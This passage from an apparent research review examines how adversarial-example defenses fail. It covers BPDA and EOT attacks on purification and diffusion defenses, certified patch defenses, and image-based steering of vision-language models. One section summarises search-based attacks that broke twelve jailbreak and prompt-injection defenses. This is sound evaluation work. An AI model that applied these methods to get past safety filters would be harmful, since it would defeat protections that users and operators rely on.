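Most attacks on images follow a gradient, a list of numbers showing how much a small change to each pixel would increase the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, takes many small steps in the direction that increases the error and moves the image back within the noise limit after each step. If the gradient is wrong, the search fails even when many images would fool the classifier, and the failure looks the same as a strong defense in a table of results.

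Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this effect and distinguished three causes, none of which removes the images that fool the classifier. Gradients shatter when a defense contains a step such as rounding, which has no useful slope. They become stochastic when the defense transforms the image at random, because a gradient computed for one random crop may be wrong for the next. They vanish or explode when the defense passes the image through a long chain of computations, which can make the gradient too small or too large to use.

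Their remedy for shattered gradients is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let $g$ be the transformation and $f$ the classifier's error on the image it receives. By the chain rule, the attacker needs

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^\top \, \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

where $J_g(x)$ describes how each pixel of the transformed image responds to each pixel of the original. For rounding, $J_g$ is zero almost everywhere, so the whole product is zero whatever the classifier does. BPDA sends the image through the real transformation but replaces $J_g$ with the identity matrix when it computes the gradient:

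$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

An attacker can reasonably ignore the purifier $g$ when computing a gradient, because $g$ is supposed to return nearly the same picture, so that $g(x) \approx x$. The defended classifier relies on this same property to stay accurate. Where $g(x)$ differs more from $x$, the attacker can compute the gradient using a smooth function that imitates $g$, such as a small trained network.

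For random defenses, the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\,[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\,[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here $T$ is the distribution from which the defense draws its transformations, and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are samples from it. The attacker needs to know $T$ but not which transformation the defense will draw for a given image.

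### How they fell

Researchers broke feature squeezing within months, before these techniques were in use. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked its color reduction by running an ordinary attack, checking after each step whether the squeezed image also fooled the classifier, and restarting many times from random starting points. On CIFAR-10 they succeeded for every image they tried. Reducing the colors to eight levels raised the average distortion the attack needed (the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values from 0 to 1) from 0.214 to 0.945, but the changes were still imperceptible. Median filtering didn't raise the required distortion at all. Combining the two methods in a detector gave little more protection than color reduction alone. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary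 Strength*, evaded the same detector by running existing attacks at stronger settings.

Athalye and colleagues then examined defenses from a single conference, ICLR 2018. They took the nine accepted papers that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. Four of the seven transform the image before classification in ways that allow a direct comparison:

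| Defense | Accuracy under attack, first reported | Under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' input transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image toward a more probable one | 46% | 9% |

Guo and colleagues' defenses combined the two properties that the team considered strengths. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against random cropping, BPDA against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both against total-variation minimization and quilting. They could make the classifier output any category they chose, using the smallest amount of noise from the original tests.

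Of the other three, a detector based on distances between images fell to 5% accuracy. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero, fell to 0%. The third, Defense-GAN, replaces an image with the closest one a generative model can produce, and it kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to the defense's imperfect search for that image, since in theory an attack against a perfect version would always succeed.

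### How rounding can enlarge an attack

Reducing the precision of pixel values can help an attacker by enlarging a small change. With eight gray levels, the permitted values are 0, 1/7, 2/7, and so on up to 1. A pixel at 0.49 rounds to 3/7, about 0.43, and a pixel at 0.51 rounds to 4/7, about 0.57. If an attacker moves the pixel from 0.49 to 0.51, a change of 0.02, the classifier receives a change of 0.14, about seven times as large. If the pixel starts at 0.43 instead, the same change of 0.02 disappears, because 0.45 still rounds to 3/7.

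For random noise, the two effects cancel on average. If pixel values are spread evenly, a shift of 0.02 crosses a rounding boundary about 14% of the time. Each crossing changes the value by 0.14, so the average change after rounding is still 0.02. An attacker who knows the boundaries can change only the pixels close to a boundary. Tests with random noise, or with noise designed for an unrounded image, would miss this attack.

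The same thing can happen inside a network. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports that storing a network's internal values at low precision to save computation made it less robust to adversarial noise. The noise is small in the image but grows from layer to layer, until it pushes internal values across rounding boundaries. The paper's remedy is to limit how much each layer can amplify a change, and low precision then improved robustness. Token selection also has a boundary, since a small rise in one token's score can make it replace another token, as with the building and the road sign in the street photograph.

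### Defenses that came with adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing new defenses reported adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen such defenses from leading conferences to represent a range of strategies, and circumvented all of them using only known techniques. This is a closer precedent for token compression than JPEG is, because the OOD-VTP, GTM and DTR papers also report adaptive attacks by the defenses' own designers. Tramèr and colleagues found that such attacks had often failed because the designers had reused one that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

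ME-Net is the purification defense among the thirteen. It randomly deletes a large share of an image's pixels and estimates the missing values from the rest, and the classifier trains on the rebuilt images. Some versions also used adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images that the developers regenerate as it changes. *ME-Net* (2019) reports that these versions were 51.9% to 52.8% accurate on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 steps of a BPDA attack, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone.

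Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the BPDA attack used by ME-Net's designers, which left 35% accuracy for ME-Net alone and 50% with adversarial training. The designers had restarted the attack many times but had not averaged over random masks within each step. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 masks, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. The combined defense was therefore worse than adversarial training alone, which gave over 40%. The attack used in training had been too weak, so the network had learned to resist the wrong images.

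Some of ME-Net's protection was real, but it came from training the classifier on images with deleted pixels rather than from deleting pixels during an attack. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the deletion step and attacked only the classifier, they couldn't push its accuracy below 10%. This version of the classifier had never trained on adversarial images, so they concluded that training on incomplete images can make a network somewhat more robust.

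Another of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, resembles top-K selection. In each layer of a network, it keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, which makes the output jump. The designers intended these jumps to disrupt gradient attacks. Combined with adversarial training, the defense reportedly kept 50% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that ordinary PGD failed to make steady progress, so they smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

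### Diffusion purification

The next generation of defenses used diffusion models, which produce images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to an attacked image and then has a diffusion model clean it. The noisy version is

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\, x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\, \epsilon$$

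where $x_a$ is the attacked image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 toward 0 as $t^*$ increases. Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images become statistically harder to tell apart as the noise grows. The theorem concerns whole collections of images and doesn't guarantee the right answer for any one of them. More noise also destroys more of the picture, so the defender has to choose a level that drowns the perturbation and spares the content, much as a token budget has to do.

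The DiffPure paper made a serious attempt to test its defense against adaptive attacks. Computing a gradient through the many cleaning steps takes a great deal of memory, so the paper used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. It then ran AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and reported accuracy up to 5.44 percentage points above the best adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 points above it on ImageNet.

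Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that numerical errors made the adjoint gradients unreliable. They computed the gradient directly where memory allowed. Elsewhere they used a surrogate that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps. On CIFAR-10, with a noise limit of 8/255, the results were much lower:

| Defense | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Under Lee and Kim's attack |
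|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO, which does not use diffusion | 47.18% | 0.00% |

Earlier attacks used adjoint gradients on DiffPure and BPDA on the other defenses. The choice of search method also mattered. Even with the better gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy, whereas PGD combined with EOT reduced it to 46.84%. *DiffAttack* (2023), which presents another successful attack on these defenses, attributes the failures of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory cost and randomness.

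Lee and Kim also proposed an improved diffusion defense. They tested it only with the attack that had broken its predecessors, as Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Keep It Real*. In a small test of their own, Räber and colleagues reduced the defense's accuracy to about 20% at a limit of 8/255. The defense took over an hour to process 100 images on one graphics card, which makes a thorough attack slow. This slowness does more to keep the reported accuracy high than to protect a user, since an attacker may need only one image.

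Papers from 2026 take some of this into account. *NADD* (2026) tests a new diffusion purifier on 512 images using PGD and EOT, averaging over 20 samples. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses and that PGD with EOT is the stronger test, yet it uses AutoAttack with full gradients for its comparison with adversarial training. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purifiers rarely restore the original image and instead tend to smooth the perturbation into a weaker, more regular one. It also explains that BPDA is much less effective against diffusion purifiers than against blurring or JPEG because a diffusion purifier changes even a clean image substantially. The assumption that $g(x) \approx x$ then fails, so the attacker needs better gradients. Diffusion purification has lost much of its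 claimed protection, but it has not collapsed as the early transformations did.

### Compression tested again

The most relevant recent evidence comes from Räber and colleagues, who tested image compression itself as a defense on ImageNet. After 400 attack steps with a noise limit of 4/255, the accuracy of a classifier with JPEG compression fell from 71.02% to 0.26%. With a neural compressor called Hyperprior, the same attack seemed to have almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 78.92%. But replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers gave about the same result, so the real gradient had been useless to the attack. When Räber and colleagues computed gradients through a network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 0.98%, and to 0.02% at a noise limit of 8/255.

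The compressor CRDR held up better when set to favor realism, meaning that it fills in plausible detail so the result looks like a natural photograph. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the high-realism version kept 19.22% accuracy after 400 attack steps, compared with 7.68% for the low-realism version. Part of this gap comes from better accuracy on clean images (62.02% against 46.14%), but the high-realism version also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy (31% against 17%). Räber and colleagues argue that obvious compression artifacts make images unlike the images the classifier was trained on, whereas realistic detail avoids this and also obscures the adversarial noise.

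This is the best counterexample to the claim that compression defenses always collapse, though the protection is modest. With only 10 attack steps, the high-realism version appeared to keep 36.10% accuracy, nearly twice its accuracy after 400 steps. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, it kept 1.30%. Adding CRDR to eleven already robust classifiers lowered the accuracy of every one.

### Language-model defenses

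The pattern continued when research moved from classifiers to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads for its user). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve defenses, most with success rates above 90%.

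The attacks mostly avoided gradients, which work poorly for text because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. In one attack, a language model proposed attack texts and learned from their scores. In another, an evolutionary search repeatedly altered the most successful texts. Two of the defenses tried to keep the model on its task, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Existing attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded over 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Filters meant to detect malicious text did little better, and the most resistant of the four let through 71% of attacks. In a contest, more than 500 people together broke every defense they faced. On a subset of the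 scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants together succeeded 100% of the time.

None of the twelve defenses compresses images, so the study adds to the general record on defenses but doesn't test token compression. It does weaken one argument for discounting the earlier history, that obfuscated gradients were peculiar to image classifiers, because these defenses failed against attackers who made little use of gradients. An attacker using an image against a vision-language model can use the same search methods and also follow gradients, because pixel values can be changed in small steps.

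### How far the comparison holds

The analogy is strongest for defenses that contain a step without a useful gradient. Q-MLLM's codebook rounds a whole vector to its nearest entry, as bit-depth reduction rounds a pixel, and BPDA is the obvious attack on it. Q-MLLM's perfect result against ImgJP with unlimited noise is also less reassuring than it seems, because Athalye and colleagues treat the failure of an unlimited attack as a sign of a poor search. Their reason is that an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image. The rule is weaker for jailbreaks, since a well-trained model might refuse a request whatever image comes with it.

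Token dropping is easier to attack than JPEG. The choice of tokens has no useful gradient, but if a method passes the kept tokens on unchanged, the attacker can compute exact gradients through them. The attacker can hold the selection fixed for one step, improve the image, and then let the defense select again. The more successful of the two working attacks on GTM did essentially this. If a defense chose its tokens at random, the attacker could average over many selections, as Tramèr and colleagues did with ME-Net's masks.

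The published tests also show signs that the attackers didn't search well. In the GTM experiments, attack success against the undefended model fell when the noise limit doubled. The larger limit allows every image that the smaller one does, so a good search should do at least as well. In the OOD-VTP experiments, an attack with no noise limit failed about a third of the time even against the undefended model. Gu and colleagues' other adaptive test reused an existing attack, CAGE. Tramèr and colleagues found similar weaknesses in papers whose defenses were later broken, but these weaknesses don't show how much less effective OOD-VTP or GTM would be against better attacks.

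The comparison is weaker when the attacker lacks access. In Räber and colleagues' tests at a limit of 4/255, JPEG kept 65.68% accuracy against an attacker who didn't know it was there and 5.19% against the best of their 10-step adaptive attacks. Many real attackers don't know which defense they face, particularly if they make an image once and can't revise it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) studies a similar case in which the person purifying the image is the adversary. Some artists add noise to pictures they publish so that AI systems can't easily edit them, and anyone who later purifies a picture has the advantage of acting second. In the paper's static test on ImageNet, DiffPure and a second purifier restored much of the classifier's accuracy. But secrecy is a limited safeguard. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76% of the time against a defense called MELON without using any knowledge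 of how it worked, and 95% of the time with that knowledge.

The analogy may also fail for models trained with compression. ME-Net's classifier kept some robustness from training on incomplete images, and Q-MLLM trains its language model on restricted tokens. OOD-VTP, GTM and DTR act on models that are already trained, so they lack this benefit. Training with a bottleneck isn't enough by itself, since InstructBLIP, which was trained with query-based compression, resisted jailbreaks hardly better than LLaVA-1.5.

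Earlier work on purification also covers a narrower threat than some compression defenses address. It concerns noise that causes a wrong label, whereas OOD-VTP's main tests use writing and pictures. Finding noise that survives JPEG compression is a different problem from finding a readable request that a model will still answer after losing most of its visual tokens. Nasr and colleagues' results are more relevant to instructions and jailbreaks, but are no more encouraging.

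A few approaches did survive. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for the two defenses in their study that used adversarial training, and the stronger of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a noise limit of about 8/255. However, adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of noise used in training, and it was difficult to scale to ImageNet. Nasr and colleagues also credit it with meaningful robustness, provided that developers generate new attacks throughout training. This record of broken defenses does not apply to defenses with certificates, which Athalye and colleagues left out of their study for that reason.

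Across the three large re-evaluations, attackers wholly or partly defeated 32 of 34 defenses. Athalye and colleagues included every paper from one conference that met their criteria, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on all the defenses they had initially selected, so the targets weren't picked only for being easy. Without other evidence about a new compression defense, its first reported robustness is therefore probably too high. How much too high is unclear, because JPEG lost practically everything while DiffPure kept almost two-thirds of its reported accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues allow that some versions of the techniques they broke may improve robustness, but they would want to see a strong adaptive test first.

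## The case for removal that comes with a guarantee

A certificate is a proof that covers every attack within its stated limit, including those nobody has invented yet, so it doesn't depend on how well a researcher searched for attacks. On the middle view, removing input protects a model only where such a proof shows that the attacker's part of the input cannot determine the answer.

### The general condition

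Let $C$ be a compressor, $x$ a clean input, and $A(x)$ the set of inputs an attacker could make from $x$ within the limit. A compression defense should meet two requirements:

$$C(x') \approx C(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in A(x)$$

$$C(x) \not\approx C(z) \quad \text{whenever } x \text{ and } z \text{ need different answers}$$

The first requirement is that the compressor removes the manipulation, and the second is that it keeps the content. Either is easy to meet alone, since a compressor can meet the first by turning every image blank or the second by changing nothing. Meeting both can be impossible. In the street photograph, an attacker who can paint over the traffic light can make a red light look green, and no compressor can recover the original color. Any guarantee therefore has to assume limits on the attacker, and it can hold only for inputs whose answer doesn't depend on the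 part the attacker controls.

A certificate needs less than the first requirement, since the compressed inputs may differ as long as the final answer stays the same. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) state the goal for a defended model $D$ as $D(x') = D(x) = y$ for every $x'$ in $A(x)$, where $y$ is the correct answer. They study adversarial patches, where the attacker can set the pixels in one small region, such as a sticker on a road sign, to anything but can't change any others.

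### Voting over strips

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, run a classifier many times on the same picture. Each run uses one narrow vertical strip, with everything else blanked out, and produces one vote for a class. One strip starts at each pixel column, wrapping around to the left edge if it reaches the right, so a picture 224 pixels wide produces 224 votes. The class with the most votes is the final prediction.

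The guarantee comes from counting the strips that a patch can touch. Suppose the patch is $m$ pixels wide and begins at column $p$, and each strip is $b$ pixels wide. A strip that begins at column $s$ covers columns $s$ to $s+b-1$, so it touches the patch only if $s$ lies between $p-b+1$ and $p+m-1$. The number of such strips is at most

$$\Delta = m + b - 1$$

All other strips look exactly as they did in the clean picture, so their votes don't change. At worst, the attacker takes $\Delta$ votes from the leading class and gives them all to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by $2\Delta$. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the two classes, the answer is safe when

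$$n_1 - n_2 > 2\Delta$$

For a patch 32 pixels wide and strips of 19 pixels, $\Delta = 32 + 19 - 1 = 50$, so the lead must exceed 100. A result of 170 votes to 40 meets this condition, because the worst attack leaves 120 to 90, but 150 to 60 does not, because moving 50 votes would make it 100 to 110. The second picture may still be safe, since a real patch might not change all 50 votes, but the count can't rule out a successful attack.

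The same argument works in reverse. If a picture may already contain a patch and the winner leads by more than 100 votes, the clean original must have had the same winner. The system can check this without knowing whether anyone attacked the picture. The winner may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and certifies.

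A connected piece of the picture is less likely to include any of the attacker's patch than the same number of scattered pixels, and it tells the classifier more about the object. Levine and Feizi give the example of an 8×8 image in which the attacker controls a 3×3 patch. Four pixels chosen independently include at least one of the attacker's pixels 46% of the time, while a 2×2 block does so 25% of the time.

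On CIFAR-10, the defense certified 57.6% of images against a 5×5 patch, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it certified 13.9% against a patch covering about 2% of the picture, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%. The best uncertified patch defense of the time had 71% clean accuracy, but an adaptive attack had already reduced its accuracy to 14%. A better attack could lower that 14% further, but the certified 13.9% holds against any patch of the stated size.

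### Dropping the blank tokens

In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) added token dropping to strip voting. A vision transformer is an image model that works on tokens, as CLIP's encoder does. For each strip, the researchers add position information to the tokens, discard every token that lies entirely in the blank area, and process the rest. With 16×16-pixel tokens, a 19-pixel strip leaves 28 or 42 of 196 tokens. The blanking happens before the first attention layer, so nothing from the hidden area can reach the remaining tokens.

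Dropping the blank tokens barely changed accuracy and saved a lot of computation. The larger gain in accuracy came from the transformer, which recognizes objects from strips better than the older ResNets do. The transformer's training included pictures reduced to strips.

| Defense, against a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture | Clean accuracy without defense | Clean accuracy with defense | Certified accuracy |
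|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting, ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| Strip voting, vision transformer | 81.8% | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| Strip voting, vision transformer, every tenth strip | 81.8% | 68.3% | 36.9% |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |

The transformer with all 224 strips took 31.5 seconds for 1,024 images, compared with 0.95 seconds for one ordinary pass. Using every tenth strip reduced the 31.5 seconds to about 3.2.

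### Hiding the patch instead

PatchCleanser hides about 8% of the picture at a time and shows the classifier the rest, whereas a 19-pixel strip shows the classifier only 8%. This difference explains most of PatchCleanser's advantage in the table. PatchCleanser also works with any image classifier.

The defender first chooses a set of masks so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, Xiang and colleagues' formula gives 36 masks of 64×64 pixels. The system classifies the picture under each mask and returns the answer if all 36 agree. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority, keeps it in place, and classifies the picture again with each mask in the set added in turn. If all these answers match the one under the first mask alone, the system returns that answer. If they don't match for any of the first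 masks, it returns the majority answer from the first round.

Xiang and colleagues prove that this procedure always returns the correct answer if the classifier is right about the clean picture under every pair of masks. The proof follows the three ways the system can return an answer:

- In the first round, the masks can't all agree on a wrong answer, because one of them covers the patch and gives the right one.
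- A wrong minority answer can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and produces a disagreement.
- A wrong majority can't win by default, because the mask that covers the patch gives a right minority answer, and that answer does survive the second round.

Unlike the vote count, this test requires the clean picture and its correct label, so a running system can't use it to check which of its answers are safe. The 62.1% estimates how often the defense will hold.

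This protection also requires more computation. The version with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per image. A faster version took 79 milliseconds and kept 82.7% clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. *CertMask* (2025) reports certified accuracy on ImageNet more than 10 points above PatchCleanser's, using only one round of masking.

### Where the counting stops working

Both methods guarantee protection only against patches up to a size the defender assumes, and protection decreases as that size rises. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of ImageNet pictures against a 64×64 patch and 20.5% against a 112×112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image. The shape and number of patches also matter. On 500 test images, certified accuracy was 68.2% against one square covering 1% of the picture, 49.8% when the attacker could choose any rectangle of that area, and 45.8% against two 1%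 squares. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises this problem for medical images, where disturbances can be irregular and spread over several regions.

These limits exclude much of what can steer a vision-language model. Faint noise across the whole picture touches all 224 strips, so a safe lead would have to exceed 448 votes, which is impossible with only 224 votes. Written instructions fit the patch model only if they are compact. On a 224-pixel image, a line of text 20 pixels high and as wide as the picture covers 9% of it, several times the area in the main tests. In a suggestive scene, every strip contains the influence, so there are no clean strips left to vote.

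Voting also needs a fixed set of answers. A classifier picks one of 1,000 classes, but two runs of a language model rarely produce the same paragraph. And some questions, such as what an invoice says, can't be answered from a strip of the image 19 pixels wide.

### Certificates for vision-language models

Recent work on patches still mostly uses classifiers. *MRCert* (2026), which addresses certification after deployment, uses ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that list several objects in a picture.

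*CertVLA* (2026) comes closest to extending certified removal to models that take both images and language. It applies covering masks to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot commands. At each step, the system looks for a mask whose predicted action stays consistent, within a calibrated tolerance, when it adds each possible second mask. It then combines these checks into a certificate for the whole episode. The certificate does not guarantee task success, since a robot can act consistently and still fail the task.

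Other certificates add noise instead of removing content. In randomized smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each, and takes the majority answer. If the majority answer has probability $p$, no change to the image shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the straight-line distance between the two images.

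In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to LLaVA 1.6 with harmful requests. To handle free text, they had a second language model label each response harmful or harmless and counted the labels. The certificate covers the label, not the wording, and assumes a limit on how often the second model is wrong. Some requests got no certificate because LLaVA mostly gave harmful answers to them. Using 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds on four graphics cards and gave about half the certified length that 10,000 copies gave.

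That length is small. With their setting of $\sigma = 0.5$, it would be about 1.6 even if all 10,000 copies produced a harmless answer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length could shift every color value in a 336×336 picture by 0.7 on the 0 to 255 scale. Attacks are commonly allowed to shift each value by up to 16.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a safety filter against an attacker who changes the image and also appends words to the text. Separate certificates for the image and the text don't guarantee robustness when both change, because an attacker can stay within both limits and still change the filter's verdict on the combination. The paper tests the method on memes whose image and text are harmless separately but harmful together. On 100 memes that at least one of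 the compared methods could certify, the average guarantee covered about three appended tokens, or an image change of length 3.76 together with one appended token. Computing the guarantee took about 500 seconds per meme.

The guarantee also relies on a very low threshold. The filter flags a meme if the estimated probability of an "unsafe" verdict exceeds 0.0046%, or about one noisy copy in 22,000. This makes harmful memes easier to certify but also makes false alarms on harmless ones more likely.

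In an experiment in the same paper's appendix, Delattre and colleagues followed an earlier method called MMCert, keeping random parts of each image and text and taking a vote over the filter's verdicts. Without removal, the filter classified all 100 memes as unsafe. When they kept half of the image patches and half of the text tokens, the average probability of an "unsafe" verdict fell to 12%, and they could certify none of the memes. They must have used a stricter threshold here than the 0.0046% for their own method, because 12% is far above that, so the two certification results aren't fairly comparable. The fall to 12% is still informative, because if a verdict depends on three details and each survives with a probability of one half, all three survive only 12.5% of the time. Voting over partial inputs works for an image of a dog, which a classifier can recognize from many different pieces,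 but it fails when the meaning depends on a few details together.

None of these methods certifies a vision-language model's ordinary written answers against the full range of manipulations. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certification best suits individual perception components and remains difficult for how a model combines its inputs, generates text and follows instructions.

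### Why a single top-K selection gives no bound

The positions of strips and masks don't depend on the image, but in top-K selection the attacker's pixels help determine which tokens the system keeps, as when the building replaced the road sign in the street photograph. The compressed version of a manipulated image can therefore differ substantially from that of the original, which violates the first requirement of the general condition.

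Token selection also doesn't limit the influence of a surviving token. A visual token that survives can attract nearly all of the attention, because the softmax fixes only the sum of the weights, whereas a strip that touches the patch controls only one vote in 224. A 32-pixel adversarial patch overlaps at most 16 image patches in LLaVA-1.5, but the encoder spreads the adversarial content to other tokens before a method such as FastV selects which to keep.

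A developer could regain a guarantee by blanking fixed regions of the image before encoding it and comparing the model's answers. PatchCleanser makes no assumption about the classifier, so it could in principle protect a vision-language model that answers multiple-choice questions. With 36 masks, the model would run 36 times per question when all the answers agree, and more times when they don't.

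## Whether the manipulation sits in the tokens that are dropped

Token dropping without a certificate can protect a model only if the dropped tokens contain the manipulation. Most selection rules keep the tokens that receive the most attention, so these defenses depend on manipulative content receiving little attention. A study of moods and colors in images and a study of jailbreaks both give reasons to doubt this assumption.

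### Pictures and colors in a cooperation game

In *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, Kenneth Ong tested whether images change how models play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player loses 1 dollar if both cooperate and 3 dollars if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 5 dollars. In a single round, a player always loses less by defecting, but both lose less if both cooperate than if both defect. Every prompt stated that there had been no earlier rounds, so the results apply only to opening moves.

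The six models date from 2024 and 2025. Ong showed them 30 generated pictures of kind or helpful people and 30 of aggressive or selfish people, all unrelated to the game, and ran 200 rounds with each picture. In a separate experiment, Ong showed the models the table of losses as an image. One version shaded mutual cooperation green and mutual defection red, and the other reversed the colors. Each model played 1,000 rounds with each version.

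| Model | Defections, kind pictures | Defections, aggressive pictures | Defections, cooperation in green | Defections, defection in green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.6% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.7% | 96.7% | 38.0% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.8% | 38.4% | 40.8% | 46.3% |
| Pixtral-12B | 63.2% | 73.3% | 3.0% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 79.4% | 79.5% | 58.2% | 60.0% |

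Aggressive pictures led to significantly more defection in every model except Llama 3.2. The colors had a significant effect on four models, by far the largest on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to the pictures but not to the colors, so resistance to one kind of suggestion doesn't imply resistance to another.

Whether Pixtral saw a picture at all mattered more than the picture's mood. It defected in 37% of rounds without an image, and even the kind pictures raised this to 63%. Ong suggests that images may simply distract some models.

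Newer models are also susceptible to suggestive images. Cherep and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that a single round of edits to lighting, background and similar features raised an image's chance of being chosen by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points.

### Masking the colored table

Ong tried token masking only on the colored table and with Pixtral-12B, using one pair of images. The method needs access to a model's attention values, which ruled out the commercial models. Masking would have been trivial for the pictures of people, since a system could discard an irrelevant picture. Ong removed the written explanation of the losses from the prompt so that the model would need the table.

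With all tokens present, Pixtral defected in 4 of 1,000 rounds when cooperation was green and in 81 of 1,000 when defection was green. The phi coefficient (φ) expresses the strength of this effect. It is 0 if color makes no difference and 1 if color fully determines the choice:

$$\phi = \frac{81 \cdot 996 - 4 \cdot 919}{\sqrt{1000 \cdot 1000 \cdot 85 \cdot 1915}} \approx 0.19$$

The numbers 996 and 919 are the rounds in which Pixtral cooperated, and 85 and 1,915 are the total defections and cooperations.

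Ong then masked between 50% and 90% of the visual tokens, using two rules to choose them. Under the first, Ong masked the tokens that received the least total attention from the model's final token. Under the second, Ong masked those that received the least first-layer attention from the instructions. The color effect faded above 70% masking but lost statistical significance only at 90%.

To check whether Pixtral could still read the table, Ong asked it eight simple questions about each version, such as how much player A loses if both players defect. At 80% masking, the model's reasoning showed that it no longer recognized anything in the image, and any correct answers appeared to be guesses. The colors therefore still detectably influenced its choices after the numbers became unreadable.

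That remaining influence may have been small. With 2,000 choices at each masking level, a φ of about 0.06 is significant at the 1% level Ong used, so most of the original effect could have disappeared by 80% masking. Ong also couldn't test statistically whether masking reduced the effect, because there was only one pair of images.

The layout of the table probably explains this. The shading fills whole cells and so appears in many tokens, while the digits occupy only a few. Any surviving token from a cell can reveal the cell's color, and a token that contains a digit usually contains some of the shading too. A method that keeps or drops whole tokens can't remove the color from such a token and leave the digit. Ong's own conclusion is that the color tokens weren't consistently among the least attended or the least related to the instructions. Ong takes the erratic effects of masking by total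 attention as a sign that a better rule might still find tokens worth removing.

### Asking the model to disregard the image

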